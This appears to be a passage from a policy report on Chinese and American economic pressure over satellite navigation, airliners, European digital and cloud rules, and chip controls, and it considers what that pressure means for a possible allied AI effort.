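Dinerman, in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, argues that China joined mainly to launch Galileo satellites on its own rockets and to learn how to build a modern navigation system. Chinese engineers probably learned from the project, but the best-documented transfer of hardware was an ordinary purchase. By June 2006 the Chinese government had ordered 18 to 20 atomic clocks from Temex, the Swiss company that also supplied Galileo. According to SpaceNews, these clocks were about three times less accurate than Galileo's clocks of the same type, and the European Space Agency controlled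 exports of a more precise type. Temex's chief executive understood that about 80 Chinese scientists had been working on atomic clocks for five or six years, which means the scientists had started before China joined Galileo.

China's attempts to stay in Galileo also suggest that it was not planning to learn what it could and then leave. It had been negotiating a role in the bodies that would succeed the Joint Undertaking, and Europe ended the partnership.

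BeiDou would most likely have grown even without the quarrel. The programme began in 1994, and in 2000 the Chinese government published a white paper that made an independent navigation system a priority. Chinese officials described Galileo as a commercial project and Compass as a strategic one. Li Yuanzheng, a member of China's legislature, said in June 2006 that the country needed navigation services enough to justify both. Europe had justified Galileo with a similar argument when GPS was already free.

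Exclusion may have had more influence on BeiDou's civilian service. Analysts had expected BeiDou to serve only the armed forces, which would have left Galileo a large civilian market in China. In November 2006, after the European decision had become likely, the state news agency Xinhua announced that BeiDou would offer an open service accurate to ten metres from 2008. The timing is consistent with a reaction to exclusion, but China was already paying for the satellites and could add an open signal at modest cost. Any haste was temporary. In 2009 a Chinese official forecast global service for 2015, but the global constellation was not complete until June 2020.

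An AI pole that accepted Chinese money and later closed its most sensitive work to China could expect a similar quarrel. Excluding China from the start would avoid the accusation of bad faith, but Chinese developers would still build their own models.

### Airbus orders and the Tianjin factory

Sun also talked about airliners at the Brussels meeting. If Boeing did not want to sell to China, he said, China would buy from Airbus, and the choice made little difference because both companies made good aircraft. The Chinese government can use that choice as a bargaining tool because it owns the largest airlines, negotiates many of their orders through a state purchasing company and has to approve the contracts. It can save up orders for a state visit, as it has often done:

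| Date | Occasion | Announced purchase |
|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | Premier Li Peng in Paris | 30 Airbus aircraft |
| December 2005 | Premier Wen Jiabao in France | 150 Airbus aircraft |
| October 2006 | President Chirac in Beijing | 150 Airbus aircraft, plus a letter of intent for 20 more |
| November 2007 | President Nicolas Sarkozy in Beijing | 160 Airbus aircraft |
| November 2017 | President Donald Trump in Beijing | 300 Boeing aircraft |
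| March 2019 | President Xi Jinping in Paris | 300 Airbus aircraft |
| April 2023 | President Emmanuel Macron in Beijing | 160 Airbus aircraft |

The totals overstate new business, since some announcements included orders that airlines had already placed. The timing was still political. The 1996 order came weeks after the United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan, and Li said that the Americans, unlike the Europeans, used the threat of sanctions. Yet Trump received an order as large as any that a European leader obtained. A purchase contract counts as bandwagoning, but China bought from both companies, so its orders are weak evidence that it wanted Europe to be independent and better evidence that it wanted two suppliers.

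China also obtained a factory. Airbus agreed to study an assembly line there when Wen placed the 2005 order, and it signed a framework agreement for a site in Tianjin during Chirac's visit a year later. The line, Airbus's first outside Europe, opened in September 2008 as a joint venture owned 51% by Airbus and 49% by Chinese partners. Workers in Tianjin assembled A320-family jets from large sections, many shipped from Europe. They gained experience of assembly and quality control, but Airbus kept the design work, which is harder to learn. A second line opened there in October 2025.

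Boeing has suffered most from this competition. It received few large Chinese orders after the trade war began in 2018. In July 2022, four Chinese airlines ordered 292 Airbus jets worth about $37 billion at list prices, and Boeing complained that geopolitical differences were holding back American exports. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute between China and the United States, Chinese airlines stopped accepting Boeing deliveries for several weeks.

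China has used the same power against Europe. In 2012 the EU began including foreign airlines in its carbon market, which would have made them pay for emissions on flights to and from Europe. Beijing barred Chinese airlines from taking part without permission and held up orders for Airbus A330s. That November the EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights. The United States, India and Russia had also objected, so the delayed orders were only part of the pressure. China agreed to buy 60 Airbus aircraft when President François Hollande visited in April 2013.

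A buyer loses some of this power when both suppliers are short of capacity. Airbus had more than 8,000 unfilled orders by 2025 and could sell most places in its production queue to someone else. China can still punish one supplier, but its airlines then have to wait longer for aircraft. A third manufacturer would help China, and it has been trying to create one for decades.

### COMAC

China began developing its own jet airliner, the Y-10, in the 1970s. It flew in 1980, but the programme ended later that decade. In the late 1990s Airbus and a Chinese state aviation company planned a jet with about 100 seats, but the project ended in 1998, and Airbus made a shorter version of the A320 instead. The Chinese government founded COMAC in May 2008, four months before Airbus opened its Tianjin line. COMAC's main product, the C919, is a single-aisle jet that competes with the A320 and the Boeing 737.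 It first flew in 2017 and began airline service in May 2023.

Air China, China Eastern and China Southern, the three largest state airlines, have each ordered 100 C919s, but production has been slow. COMAC delivered 13 in 2024 and about 15 in 2025, far fewer than it had originally planned for that year. Airbus delivered 793 aircraft of all types in 2025, and Boeing delivered 600. European regulators have not yet certified the C919, and in 2025 the head of their agency expected certification to take another three to six years.

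The C919 also depends on Western parts. Its engines come from CFM, a joint venture of General Electric and France's Safran that grew out of the engine project President Nixon approved in 1973. The US government suspended licences for these engines in late May 2025 and restored them in early July, as part of a wider dispute that included Chinese restrictions on rare-earth exports. BeiDou faced no comparable obstacle once Chinese companies could make their own atomic clocks. COMAC gives Beijing some bargaining power over Airbus and Boeing in the long run, but for now it cannot replace either.

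### Praise for European autonomy, and its limits

For more than twenty years, Chinese leaders have encouraged Europe to act independently of Washington. In October 2003, the month of the Galileo agreement, Beijing published its first policy paper on the EU, in which it welcomed European integration and asked the EU to lift the arms embargo imposed after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The EU kept the embargo, partly because the United States opposed lifting it.

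On 7 April 2021 Xi used the EU's own phrase when he told the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, that he hoped the EU would judge matters independently and truly achieve "strategic autonomy". On 1 April 2022 he urged the EU's leaders to form their own view of China and adopt an independent policy towards it. On 11 April 2025, shortly after Trump announced high tariffs on most countries, Xi told the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, that China saw the EU as an important pole in a multipolar world. He asked Europe to join China in resisting "unilateral bullying".

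Beijing was much less supportive when the EU acted independently against Chinese interests. Two weeks before Xi's call with Merkel, the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and one organisation over abuses in Xinjiang. China responded the same day with broader sanctions that covered members of the European Parliament and researchers. Xi's appeal for European autonomy was therefore also a request to reverse a decision that the EU had coordinated with Washington.

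China treated Lithuania more harshly. In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, and Chinese customs soon stopped clearing most Lithuanian goods. Companies in other EU countries reported that China was also blocking products with Lithuanian parts. This gave German manufacturers a reason to press Lithuania to give way. The EU brought a WTO case in January 2022 but suspended it two years later.

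China also tried to divide the EU over electric cars. While the Commission was preparing extra tariffs on Chinese-made cars in 2024, Beijing opened investigations into European brandy, pork and dairy products. Brandy mattered most to France, which supported the tariffs, and pork mattered most to Spain. After visiting Beijing that September, Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez called for the EU to reconsider. In the October vote, ten governments supported the tariffs, five opposed them and twelve, including Spain, abstained. The Commission imposed the tariffs anyway, and China later put duties on European brandy.

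## American reactions to European defence and digital sovereignty, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 onwards, American officials objected to a series of European measures in defence and computing. They made their strongest threats over digital taxes and competition rules, which cost American companies money but do not build European capacity. Defence funds and cloud procurement rules are more like an allied AI pole, because they pay for European capacity or reserve customers for it.

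### The European Defence Fund

In 1998 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, wrote that European defence cooperation should not separate Europe from NATO, duplicate NATO's work or discriminate against NATO members outside the EU. Two decades later the EU was preparing the European Defence Fund (EDF), which would pay companies from several countries to develop military equipment together. It had also set up Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework in which groups of EU governments run joint defence projects.

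On 1 May 2019 Ellen Lord of the Pentagon and Andrea Thompson of the State Department wrote to Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief, to object to the draft rules for the European Defence Fund (EDF) and Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), the EU's framework for joint defence projects. A company in the EU with an owner from outside it could receive EDF money only if the member state where it was based approved guarantees that the owner would not restrict the work, see sensitive information or control the resulting intellectual property. Countries outside the EU could not restrict the use of the results either. That rule conflicted with American law, which requires Washington's permission to export a weapon containing certain American parts.

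Lord and Thompson thought the rules would shut out American companies in practice and produce equipment that worked poorly with NATO's. They hinted that the United States might consider similar restrictions on European companies. The EU replied two weeks later that its defence market was more open than the American one. Mogherini said about 81% of international defence contracts in Europe went to American firms.

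The EU kept the main restrictions when it adopted the EDF regulation in April 2021. The fund received about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027 rather than the €13 billion the Commission had requested, but governments made that cut in a general budget bargain during the pandemic. EU governments were spending more than €200 billion a year on defence at the time, so the Americans were probably more worried about the precedent than about the money.

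In November 2020 the EU adopted rules that let a non-EU country join a PESCO project if it shared the EU's values, contributed something substantial and did not make the project dependent on it. In 2021 the United States, Canada and Norway joined a project on moving troops and equipment across Europe. The letter was one of several reasons for the rule change. Another was that Britain was leaving the EU and some member states wanted to keep it involved. The United States did not carry out the retaliation it had hinted at.

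American officials pressed for access again in 2025, when the EU prepared €150 billion in loans for joint arms purchases. The EU required at least 65% of the cost of components to come from its own members, Ukraine and a few other European countries. President Donald Trump was then urging Europeans to spend far more on defence, so American officials cannot have been objecting that Europe would become too strong.

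### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax applies to a company's revenue from activities such as online advertising and marketplaces. Governments tax revenue rather than profit because large technology companies can record their profits in low-tax countries. France enacted a 3% tax in July 2019 for companies with digital revenue above €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. Most companies above those thresholds were American.

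The US trade office, USTR, opened a Section 301 investigation before the French tax became law. In December 2019 it found that the tax discriminated against American companies and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods. France postponed collection during 2020 while the two governments negotiated. USTR settled on a 25% tariff on about $1.3 billion of goods, including cosmetics and handbags, but suspended it before it took effect.

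President Joe Biden's administration continued these cases. In June 2021 it announced 25% tariffs on about $2.1 billion of goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and suspended them the same day. That October, governments agreed on a plan for sharing the right to tax large multinationals. Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain could keep their digital services taxes until the plan took effect, but would then give companies credit for part of what they had paid, and in return the United States dropped the tariffs. The plan never took effect, so the countries went on collecting the taxes.

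A similar threat worked much better against Canada. On 27 June 2025 Trump ended trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later Canada withdrew it, just before the first payments were due. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States and was negotiating alone. If an AI pole included Canada, Washington could put far more pressure on Canada than on most of the other members.

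### Threats over the EU's digital laws

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest online platforms can favour their own services, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content and assess the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6%. Neither law mentions nationality, but most of the companies with the strictest duties are American. The European Commission says this reflects their size.

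In February 2025, Trump directed officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations they judged unfair to American companies. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) cites the directive as part of growing American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules.

The trade deal the two sides published on 21 August 2025 settled little of this dispute. The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which telephone companies wanted large online services to pay, but it refused to negotiate over the DMA or the DSA. Four days later Trump threatened to impose additional tariffs on every country whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, and to restrict its access to American chips.

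The chip threat matters more for an AI pole than any of the tariffs, because Trump proposed to use control over AI hardware in a dispute about taxes and platform rules. A pole could lose chip supplies because one of its members had fined Google, even if Washington had no complaint about the pole's own work.

The EU continued to enforce its laws. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 under its older competition rules and fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the DSA on 5 December. On 16 December USTR responded by publicly naming nine companies with European headquarters or origins: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral AI, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. USTR said these companies operated freely in the United States and warned that American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services.

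USTR did not accuse Mistral, France's leading AI developer, of anything. USTR's list also included a delivery company and an advertising group. It seems to have chosen well-known firms that had American customers and could press their own governments. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the DSA, and four campaigners from entering the United States.

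In late June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported. Because the threat applied to individual countries, it gave each government a reason to abandon its plans whatever the others did. The threat did not cover existing taxes, which suggests that Trump thought it would be easier to prevent new taxes than to get existing ones repealed.

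A group of American lawmakers asked Trump in July to open a Section 301 investigation into the DMA and the DSA. They argued that the laws fall disproportionately on companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, a claim the Commission has consistently rejected (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). An investigation would give Trump a legal basis for tariffs or for the restrictions on services that USTR had described in December.

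### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, together with a new law on chips. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three foreign providers control more than 70% of the market. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce the public sector's reliance on foreign suppliers.

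The Act would sort cloud services into four levels of independence from foreign governments. The criteria in the table come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and the account of the highest level comes from Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

| Level | Who may control the provider | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
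| 1 | Any owner, unless its home country requires early reports of software flaws to the authorities | An EU legal base, with equipment and data in the EU |
| 2 | A foreign owner, if safeguards prevent its government from seeing data or disrupting the service | Staff and technical support in the EU, and an independent audit |
| 3 | An EU owner, or one from a country the Commission has approved | Staff with EU citizenship |
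| 4 | An EU owner only | A high-level security certificate and effective control of all software components |

The condition on software flaws would probably exclude Chinese-controlled providers even from level 1, because China has required companies since 2021 to report such flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. American providers could reach level 1 fairly easily and might reach level 2. The safeguards at level 2 closely follow the wording of the EDF guarantees, so the Commission has taken a test it developed for weapons research and applied it to ordinary computing.

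An American-controlled provider could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States. The Commission would first have to find, among other things, that the country:

- has a relevant EU decision recognising its protection of personal data;
- cannot force providers to interrupt a service or enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not accept;
- does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology;
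- opens its cloud market and public contracts to European companies.

The United States would have difficulty meeting the second and third conditions. American sanctions apply to American companies wherever they work, and export controls can stop them from supplying foreigners. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities demand data that these companies hold abroad, which makes a further condition, on government access, hard to meet. An American company with excellent security could still fail the conditions because of these laws.

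That June, Washington demonstrated the risk by cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The suspension came nine days after the Commission presented its proposals (Mondaq, *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*).

Services built on American technology could still reach level 3 if a European company controlled them. S3NS, for example, is a French company controlled by the defence group Thales that sells cloud services based on Google's software. The criteria also leave out hardware, so a European provider could fill a data centre with Nvidia chips and qualify for the highest level, even though Washington could block the next delivery. The Act would protect data and running services much better than it would protect the supply of computing power.

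Every public body would have to buy cloud services of at least level 1. National governments would assess which public activities help preserve public order, including defence, policing and border control, and decide whether each needed level 2, 3 or 4. Buyers could make exceptions if they found no adequate recognised service or if the cost would be disproportionate. Private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, but the Commission could later make them compulsory.

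The Act has little money of its own. Between 2028 and 2034 it would receive about €34.6 million from the EU budget, nearly three-quarters of it for staff, and about €54.3 million from fees. Together that is less than 1% of the €10 billion in public money planned for the AI gigafactories. Larger funds would have to come from other EU programmes, and governments are still negotiating the budgets of those programmes for that period.

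Frontier AI is nevertheless among the Act's stated aims. The Commission could recognise "frontier AI priority projects" and help them obtain computing time. The annexes call for European models that have advanced reasoning abilities and combine text, images and other data. This part of the Act comes closest to an AI pole, but it would not create a joint laboratory or commit governments to pay for one.

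The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* says that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, decide on the Act on equal terms. They had not adopted it by 18 November 2026, when European Parliament Research still listed it as legislation in progress. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament wanted the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. On 27 November, LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) warned that the final text might drop the advantage for European suppliers. Most of the rules would apply one year after the Act entered into force.

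### Reactions to rules on cloud services

American officials had objected to similar rules before the Commission proposed the Act. France's SecNumCloud certificate, revised in 2022, limits non-European shareholders to 24% of a provider individually and 39% together. EU officials considered ownership rules for an EU-wide certificate. In 2023, under Biden, USTR listed these policies as foreign trade barriers. American companies and several EU governments also opposed the ownership rules, and a 2024 draft of the EU certificate left them out. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state in Trump's second administration, later argued more broadly against digital sovereignty in an essay.

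CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, attacked the new proposal on the day of publication, describing its levels 3 and 4 as closed-market requirements. The association also argued that no major technology-producing country, including the EU itself, could meet the conditions for approval (Peters 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*).

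That argument is partly right, because most large economies impose sanctions and control some exports. However, the Commission's proposal allows foreign sanctions that are legitimate under European law, so a country whose policies closely matched the EU's would have a better chance of approval than the United States. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and Britain while preparing the proposal. Approval would matter to an AI pole that extended beyond the EU, since companies from its non-EU members could not otherwise provide the more sensitive services.

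CCIA Europe also commissioned the study behind the estimate that the Act would cost €115 billion. It represents companies that would lose business, so the figure needs independent checking before anyone treats it as the likely cost.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American business, made a more political argument in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026). It argues that Europe should trust American cloud companies as the American government trusts European companies with sensitive work. Its examples include Thales, which supplies passport covers and border identity systems, Airbus, which is providing the basic structure for 42 military communications satellites, and Leonardo DRS, which makes parts for ballistic missile submarines.

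Leonardo DRS works under an agreement with the Pentagon that limits what its Italian parent can see and control. This resembles level 2 of the EU's framework, which also accepts foreign owners with safeguards, so the example helps the Chamber's case less than it appears to. The Chamber has a stronger case against levels 3 and 4, where an American provider cannot make up for its nationality with better safeguards.

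European opinion is divided too. In *Cloud AI Development Act*, the German industry association Bitkom welcomes the proposal but wants it to remain open to trusted partners. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative, partly because its stricter requirements depend on whether an activity helps to preserve public order.

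CCIA Europe and Irion therefore expect nearly opposite results from the same text. Much depends on the national risk assessments. American providers would keep most of their public customers if governments put only defence and intelligence work in the upper levels, but could lose a large market if governments also included hospitals, tax offices and energy networks. The Commission could overrule an assessment it considered too weak.

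### Exclusion or rival capability

American objections in these disputes have mostly concerned lost sales. Lord and Thompson mentioned duplication of NATO's work, but their specific complaints were about eligibility, intellectual property and export rights. CCIA Europe supports the goal of tripling data centre capacity but objects to restrictions on who can supply it. In the August 2025 trade deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres, so Washington was promoting European AI capacity built with American parts.

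These American reactions are weaker evidence about a successful AI pole than they seem. No European project between 2019 and 2026 came close to replacing the leading American models, so Washington had little rival capability to object to. In the Galileo dispute, American officials became most insistent when a European signal threatened a military advantage. They might react the same way to a frontier model that was good at cyberattacks or weapons design, even if the pole bought all its chips from Nvidia.

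An AI pole would also need early customers, and public contracts are an obvious source. Reserving them for the pole would help it grow but would also provoke the objection that Washington has raised most consistently. Members could reduce the conflict by paying for research and computing directly and letting American companies compete for ordinary government work. The pole would then have less guaranteed income and depend more on taxpayers.

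### What the threats achieved

| European or Canadian measure | American pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund | Hint of similar restrictions, 2019 | The EU kept the main rules |
| European digital services taxes | Tariffs announced and suspended, 2019 to 2021 | Five European countries kept their taxes and promised future credits |
| EU-wide cloud certificate | Trade complaints and lobbying | A 2024 draft dropped the ownership rules |
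| Canadian digital services tax | End of trade talks, June 2025 | Canada withdrew the tax |
| Network usage fees | Tariff negotiations, 2025 | The EU promised not to adopt them |
| DMA and DSA | Threats of tariffs, chip restrictions and fees, 2025 and 2026 | The EU kept the laws and continued to issue fines |

American pressure worked best against measures still under discussion and against a country negotiating alone. It did not make the EU repeal a law. A few doubtful governments can weaken a draft, but a law is hard to change once the Parliament and 27 governments have approved it. The Cloud and AI Development Act is still a draft and therefore vulnerable to pressure, as an AI pole would be until its members had signed a treaty and committed money.

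American pressure may not fully explain Washington's successes, which were greatest where it had European support. Several European governments opposed network usage fees and ownership rules because they feared higher prices or valued their links with American companies.

### Continuity between administrations

Albright's 1998 warning against discrimination concerned NATO members that the EU might leave out, but later administrations applied the same principle to companies. In 2015 President Barack Obama suggested that European action against Google and Facebook was sometimes commercially motivated. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, made a similar complaint in December 2021, saying that the planned DMA and DSA would disproportionately affect American technology companies.

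The methods have changed much more. Trump's first administration used Section 301 against particular taxes. Biden kept those cases open but settled most of them through negotiation, and did not threaten tariffs over the DMA. In 2024 his trade office shortened its list of complaints about foreign digital regulation, on the grounds that governments had a right to regulate in the public interest. Trump's second administration has combined taxes, content rules, competition fines and aircraft loans in one dispute, and has threatened to restrict chip supplies and visas as well as to impose tariffs.

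Cooperation has continued during these disputes, and the EU has joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco 2026), written for the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the United States should offer its allies a stake in building new technology instead of exploiting their dependence. The Biden administration took that approach when it joined the PESCO transport project. The United States had less to lose there than it would in AI, because the project helped American troops move across Europe and did not compete with an American product.

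## Beijing's response to Chip 4 and allied chip controls, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 the United States asked Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to coordinate their semiconductor policies with its own, a proposal that journalists called Chip 4. Beijing urged South Korea to act independently of Washington, as it had long urged Europe to do. It did not punish Japan, South Korea or Taiwan for taking part. From 2023 it restricted exports of metals and some chips, mostly in response to American measures, and the restrictions hurt allied companies as well as American ones.

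### What Washington proposed

No member of the proposed group could make an advanced chip alone, and an AI processor usually requires contributions from all four. American companies lead in chip design, design software and much of the manufacturing equipment. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix dominate memory chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals, silicon wafers and other materials.

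President Joe Biden's administration proposed the Chip 4 group in March 2022, during a chip shortage that had stopped production at many car factories. According to Tech Wire Asia's *Is there really a Chip 4 Alliance?*, the administration wanted a forum where governments and companies would coordinate supply security, training, research and subsidies. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Challenges and Opportunities for the "Chip 4" Group* (2022) says the group could also align export controls and reduce China's part in the supply chain.

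The American Institute in Taiwan, which serves as the US embassy there, hosted a preliminary online meeting on 28 September 2022. The first formal meeting followed on 16 February 2023 and lasted an hour. A Taiwanese official told the Taipei Times (2023) that the participants discussed an early-warning system for shortages but not export controls or relations with China. The group appears to have held no formal meeting since.

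Chip 4 remained a consultation partly because its members compete. Samsung and TSMC seek the same contract-manufacturing customers, and South Korean companies did not want to share trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S.-Proposed Chip 4 Alliance Faces Opposition from Partners*. Japan had restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019 during a dispute over wartime labour. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's economic security minister, warned that security measures should not hold back business or innovation. Taiwan's participation was also awkward because none of the other three recognises it as a state.

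Washington also had a quicker way to restrict China's access to chip technology. On 7 October 2022, nine days after the preliminary meeting, it announced broad controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and work by Americans for Chinese chip companies. The rules covered many foreign products made with American technology, so Washington needed cooperation mainly from the Netherlands and Japan, whose machines could replace American ones. The Netherlands was not in Chip 4, and American officials negotiated with both countries outside the group.

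### What Chinese officials said

Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, responded to the Chip 4 proposal on 19 July 2022, after South Korean media reported that Washington wanted an answer from Seoul by the end of August. He accused the United States of "coercive diplomacy" and of trying to move industries by force, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 19, 2022*. He asked "relevant parties" to consider their own long-term interests, but did not criticise South Korea.

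A week later, Zhao gave figures for those interests, saying that trade between China and South Korea was $362 billion in 2021 and that 60% of South Korea's chip exports went to China (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 26, 2022*). He made no threat, but the figures would have reminded South Korean officials how much they could lose.

The commerce ministry was milder. Its spokeswoman, Shu Jueting, said Chip 4 should support stable supply chains and not discriminate against or exclude others (Xu, Qiu and Woo, Reuters). That left Seoul room to join without defying Beijing, as long as the group was harmless to China.

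Foreign Minister Wang Yi raised the subject indirectly when he met his South Korean counterpart, Park Jin, in Qingdao on 9 August. *Wang Yi* (2022), the Chinese foreign ministry's first account of the meeting, lists five commitments he wanted the two countries to make, starting with "independence regardless of external interference". The ministry's second account, *China and ROK Agree to Jointly Keep Industrial and Supply Chains Stable* (2022), says Wang accused "certain countries" of politicising the economy and asked South Korea to join China in resisting this. Neither account names Chip 4 or the United States. The ministers agreed to hold a dialogue on supply chains and to speed up talks on extending their free trade agreement.

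The next day another spokesman, Wang Wenbin, called parts of the American CHIPS and Science Act economic coercion. The act provided about $52 billion for the chip industry and limited recipients' investments in China. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*, he added that China would develop through its own strength and that no restriction would stop it.

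State media were harsher than the ministries. K-ERC's *China Trying to Keep South Korea Outside U.S.-led Semiconductor Alliance* (2022) recounts that the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, compared South Korean membership to commercial suicide. Unnamed observers in the newspaper's coverage warned of losses if South Korea "blindly" joined an American effort to suppress Chinese technology. China Daily's *Global supply chains are no place for US to play clique-building games* (2022) aimed its criticism at Washington. Such commentary may show what officials want foreigners to fear, but it does not commit the government to act. The ministry statements of that summer contained no comparable warning.

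The official complaints had some basis, since Washington did want to reduce China's role and did press Seoul for an answer. But China had put much harsher pressure on South Korea only a few years earlier. After Seoul agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, Beijing stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, which had provided the land for the system.

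### South Korea's exposure

Zhao's figure of 60% included chips shipped through Hong Kong. Factories in China put many of these chips into phones and computers for export, so the figure overstates how much South Korea depended on Chinese consumers. Even so, these shipments were a large share of South Korea's most valuable export. Samsung also made about 40% of its flash memory, which stores data, in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made a similar share of its DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi.

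China had limited power over this trade because Samsung and SK Hynix together made about 70% of the world's DRAM in 2022, and Chinese electronics companies could not easily have replaced them. During the THAAD dispute, Beijing punished retailers, tourism and entertainers, while South Korean chip exports to China kept growing. If Beijing had wanted to punish Seoul over Chip 4, it would probably have chosen similar targets. Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister and a semiconductor engineer, urged caution about joining because of the effect on other industries (Kan, 2022, *South Korea's ICT minister calls for caution on joining Chip 4*).

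China had threatened South Korean companies' sales, but the United States controlled whether their Chinese factories could stay modern. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi use American equipment, which the October 2022 rules would have stopped them from replacing or upgrading. The United States gave both companies a one-year exemption and made it indefinite in 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the exemption. China's Ministry of Commerce responded with *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Revocation of Validated End-User Authorization*, which presented China as the defender of a global industry against American selfishness. Washington later replaced the indefinite exemption with annual approval for 2026.

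### How Seoul hedged

South Korea took part in Chip 4 but played down its participation. It was the last of the four to confirm that it would attend the preliminary meeting. Its officials preferred the name "semiconductor supply chain consultative body" to "alliance". One official objected to the American deadline in July 2022. In February 2023, an official from South Korea's mission in Taipei led the delegation, and staff from two ministries in Seoul only observed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-US-Japan-Taiwan 'Chip 4' Operation Begins in Earnest*.

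Park had explained this position to Wang in Qingdao. According to a South Korean official quoted in the Korea Daily's *Park tries to assuage Wang on chips in Qingdao* (2022), Park said that the decision to attend served South Korea's interests and did not target any country. He also suggested that South Korea could act as a bridge for China. Wang replied that he expected Seoul to keep making sound judgements. The official summary from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions the new supply-chain dialogue but, like the Chinese accounts, leaves out Chip 4.

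Commercial interest explains most of this caution. Talks among the four had already been slow for a year when Beijing began its public campaign in July 2022. Samsung's worry about trade secrets had nothing to do with China, and Japan and Taiwan had reservations of their own. Even if Beijing had said nothing, a South Korean government would have hesitated to endanger its companies' largest market.

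Chinese pressure probably affected how South Korea took part in Chip 4 more than whether it did. The Global Taiwan Institute reports that Samsung's chip managers told their government they wanted the company to "seek understanding from China" before negotiating with Washington. China's retaliation over THAAD gave them reason to be careful. We can't separate fear of retaliation from ordinary commercial caution here, because retaliation would have hurt the same sales. In any case, the result was acceptable to Beijing, since South Korea attended but the group did nothing that harmed China.

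A second test came in spring 2023, when China opened a security review of Micron, the American memory-chip maker. Washington reportedly asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking Micron's Chinese customers if Beijing banned its products. Shu objected that the United States was forcing other countries into protectionism, according to Xinhua's *US stipulation deterring ROK chip exports to China opposed* (2023). In May China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, and a South Korean vice minister said that companies would make their own decisions. The restriction punished an American company and let South Korean ones gain, so it had the effect of a wedge strategy, whether or not anyone planned it as one.

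### Equipment limits and the first mineral controls

The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed with Washington in early 2023 to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machinery. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuit patterns on silicon, and the Netherlands had never allowed it to sell them to China. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. From September, ASML also needed licences to export its better deep-ultraviolet machines, the next most capable type. Neither country's rules named China.

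These limits did more damage to China than anything the Chip 4 group discussed, but Beijing's direct response to the two allies was mostly to complain. In April 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, reminded his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once suppressed Japan's chip industry, and argued that Japan should not help Washington do the same to China. Beijing did not ban ASML or the big Japanese equipment makers from the Chinese market, because it needed their machines. Chinese factories bought as many as they could before the licence rules took effect, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

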